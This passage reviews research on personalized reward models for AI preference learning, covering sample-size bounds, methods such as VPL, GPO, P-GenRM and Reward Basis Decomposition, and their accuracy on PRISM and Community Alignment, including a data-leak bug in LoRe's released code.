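Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analyze how to divide a labeling budget. Suppose m people each make n comparisons, and the loss runs from 0 to 1. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in the data differs from the true average across the population by at most

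(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the average variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss from person to person. Extra comparisons per person reduce only the W term, whereas extra people reduce the whole bound. With 95% confidence and illustrative values of W = 0.05 and B = 0.01, the bound is:

| People | Comparisons each | Error bound |
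|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

The bound concerns how well a dataset represents the population, not whether it reveals individual tastes. Taken literally, it favors asking as many people as possible one question each, but one forced choice per person can't separate two equally large groups with opposite preferences. When Barreto and colleagues apply their theory to newcomers, they assume the model receives further comparisons from each one. A sensible dataset would therefore include many people and enough choices from each to estimate a few weights.

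A second bound, for the model that training selects, also grows with the variety of models training can choose from. Letting the model distinguish between people increases this variety. If everyone agrees, making this distinction brings no benefit, and a pooled model usually needs fewer comparisons. The better fit can outweigh the extra uncertainty if people disagree.

The experiments used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a newcomer, a 2-billion-parameter model with 32 learned base functions predicted about 70% of that person's choices. Barreto and colleagues also fitted only the last layer of a model trained on pooled data to each newcomer. This did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged, which suggests that pooled training had not kept the features on which people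 differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, performed at chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

These simulated tastes were exact weighted sums of features, as the method assumes. In a harder test, the researchers used existing reward models to simulate the users and removed comparisons on which at most two models disagreed with the rest. The method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

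### Codes, starting points and written profiles

Other methods also use shared structure but learn about the newcomer differently. VPL, the variational method, uses a network to turn someone's past choices into a range of likely codes, and the reward model scores responses using a code drawn at random from that range. The randomness encourages the model to give sensible scores for codes it hasn't seen. On simulated users, VPL matched PReF after five answers from a newcomer but stopped improving after ten, while PReF continued to improve.

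Meta-learning trains a model to adapt quickly. GPO does this with a network that learns, across many people, to predict someone's next choice from their earlier ones. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead learn good starting weights w₀ for the formula above. A newcomer's weights come from a small step that reduces the loss L_u on their own comparisons:

w_u = w₀ − α × (slope of L_u at w₀),

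where α is the size of the step. During training, the method takes this step using 10% of a person's comparisons and tests the result on the other 90%. It then adjusts w₀ and the base functions to make such steps work better. It also gives more weight to people whose loss remains high after the step.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a person from their past choices, list criteria for the current prompt, and score both answers against those criteria. Because the criteria depend on the prompt, they could in principle capture conditional judgments, such as wanting brevity while driving but not in casual conversation. The model can also repeat the process several times and average the scores, or include scores based on the choices of similar people.

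### Eight methods side by side

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on TL;DR, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, using the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for reward modeling. P-RLHF, which PAFO builds on, did best on all three. It beat separate reward models for each user by up to 6%, so sharing information between users helped. The separate models still came second, with far more data than most real users would provide.

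On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, almost all the methods performed about the same. The exception, which showed the language model three of the user's most relevant past choices, did little better than guessing. The large gains were on the two synthetic datasets.

P-RLHF only partly captured the preferences of the one minority user in Personal-LLM, and a separate model captured them much better. The PAFO experiments showed the same bias toward common preferences.

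P-RLHF has no built-in way to handle new users. Dong and colleagues tested GPO on new users in Personal-LLM with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons, and it performed nearly as well as separate models trained on each user's full dataset. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely beat the pooled model. But these new users were simulated, and even 30 comparisons is more than the median PRISM participant provided.

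Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalization harms a reward model's other abilities. They took a model that already performed well on safety and reasoning tests and fine-tuned it separately for each user. Its accuracy on those tests fell by up to 20% with the synthetic datasets but stayed roughly stable with TL;DR. Retraining a whole model on one person's choices therefore carries a risk. Methods that leave the model fixed and fit only a few weights might do less damage, but the experiment didn't test them.

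### Separating shared and personal preferences

A personalized model can beat an existing reward model without learning anything about individuals, simply by learning what the dataset's annotators like on average. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a method that separates these two sources of improvement. It splits each person's weights into a shared part w̄ and a personal part δ_u:

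r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model uses to represent the answer, and V contains the K shared directions. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, with separate penalties on the shared and personal parts. Setting every δ_u to zero gives a pooled model, so comparing it with the full model measures what the personal parts contribute.

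The researchers applied this to 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and to 1,029 people from PRISM, who had far fewer. On Community Alignment, they compared it with LoRe using the same data and between 1 and 20 directions:

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| existing reward model | not trained on this data | 64% |
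| LoRe | 99.5% | 61% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 72.5% | 67% |

LoRe memorized its training data and did worse than the model it started from. With only one direction, it could memorize little and nearly matched that model. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to regularization rather than capacity.

The entire gain from Reward Basis Decomposition came from its shared part. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The change was also about zero on PRISM. On Community Alignment, removing the penalty on personal weights didn't help, so excessive shrinkage can't explain the lack of improvement. The 37 people with at least 250 comparisons didn't benefit either.

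Eldagla and colleagues then froze the shared part and fitted personal weights for 60 newcomers to Community Alignment:

| Comparisons from each newcomer | Shared part only | With personal weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Accuracy was lower on average at every budget, but the drop after five comparisons was no larger than the variation between the three runs. A penalty suited to samples this small would probably have kept the personal weights close to zero and avoided most of the drop. Even so, there is no sign in the results that a few comparisons helped.

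### Could the method have found personal tastes?

As a check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known preferences over ten concepts, such as formatting. A single direction fitted to all these users together predicted 52% of their choices, while separate directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On the human datasets PRISM and Community Alignment, using a person's own direction instead of another person's gave about zero advantage.

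In the same experiment, Reward Basis Decomposition reached 89% accuracy with one direction because it could give some users a positive weight and others a negative one. LoRe needed a second direction to match that accuracy because its weights can't be negative.

The researchers also planted preferences in PRISM's own answers. They removed any existing preference along one direction, then gave two groups opposite preferences along it. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. The few comparisons PRISM has per person are therefore enough to reveal a strong, simple difference.

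Real differences between people could be weaker than the planted signal or take another form. The planted signal was at least half as large as the typical difference between two answers' representations, and it pointed the same way on every prompt. A preference for detail about medicine but brevity about cooking would be harder to detect. The method can learn this preference only if the fixed representation already combines subject and length in a suitable way. That representation came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and in Barreto and colleagues' simulations, such features were a poor basis for personalization.

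A few people could also have benefited without much change in the average. If four of the 200 Community Alignment users had each gained 10 points, average accuracy would have risen by only 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The result is therefore evidence against large gains for most of these annotators, but it provides little evidence about whether a very small minority benefited.

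One would also expect a null result if much of the disagreement in these datasets came from people who would change their answers when asked again. The experiment does not distinguish these unstable choices from stable ones that the method failed to represent.

The shared direction is also hard to interpret. It doesn't simply measure length, since word count predicted only 51% of choices. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for concepts such as confidence and fluency, derived from examples written by a language model. Those directions changed when a different language model wrote the examples. The two directions for repetition had a cosine of −0.25, which is closer to unrelated (0) than to matching (1). A direction named after a familiar concept may therefore not represent anything simple or stable.

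### Which methods beat a pooled model on PRISM?

The table compares personalized methods with the pooled model from the same study. The studies selected and divided PRISM's data differently, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

| Study | Method | Pooled model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | LoRe | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | LoRe | 64.4% | 63.0% |
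| Cai and colleagues | VPL | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | GPO | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | learned starting weights | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | VPL | 63.3% | 58.3% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | P-GenRM | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores | 63.3% | 68.1% |

LoRe's original advantage appears to come from a data formatting bug. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored chosen answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its brackets and quotation marks. Fixing this lowered LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons from about 98% to 59%. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures. The bug may not fully explain the advantage, because the code with the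 bug gave 98%, not the published 71%, and a pooled model trained on the same files should have been able to use the same clue.

Cai and colleagues' method gains half a point over the pooled model when both use the same representation of the answers. Its best published result, 65.3%, uses a newer representation for which the study reports no result from the pooled model. Without the extra weight on people with high losses, the method scored 64.5%, almost the same as the pooled model. It also did only slightly worse with one base function than with two. With one function, a person's weight can change a ranking only by reversing it, which happened in 13 of 1,000 fits in Eldagla and colleagues' experiment. Most of the small gain may therefore come from better training of the shared part.

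Cai and colleagues also report that their method helps the people whose choices are hardest to predict. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring 10% of people averaged 37.9%, compared with about 36% when the method learned each person's weights without meta-learning. But low scores alone don't show that these people have unusual tastes, because some people will score low by chance. If the method's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest 10% would still average about 37%.

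P-GenRM has the strongest positive result. It beat the pooled model by 2 points on a version of PRISM filtered for users whose preferences seemed suitable for personalization, and by 5.5 points on similarly filtered Arena data. However, the two models differ in more than personalization, because P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning, which it learned from examples produced by OpenAI's o3 model, and went through additional reinforcement learning. The further gain from averaging may partly reflect fewer random errors, which would also help a judge that had no information about the user.

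The published comparisons of training stages don't include a version of P-GenRM trained without user histories. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the model relied only on the choices of eight similar people, which suggests that the histories matter. But a model trained to follow a person's history could be misled by someone else's and still gain little from that person's own. Comparing P-GenRM with the same model trained without histories would be a fairer test.

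Zhang, Lin and colleagues come closer to this in a preliminary test with o3, which judged a 15% sample of the PRISM data without any special training:

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 62.4% |
| a profile inferred by the model | 64.0% |
| the user's written instructions for an AI | 64.2% |
| both, plus the user's ratings of what matters | 66.2% |

The judge stayed the same, so the added information is a more plausible cause of the improvement, but the researchers give no margins of error. The largest gain came when the judge also received what users had said they wanted. A method that learns only from comparisons would have to infer this.
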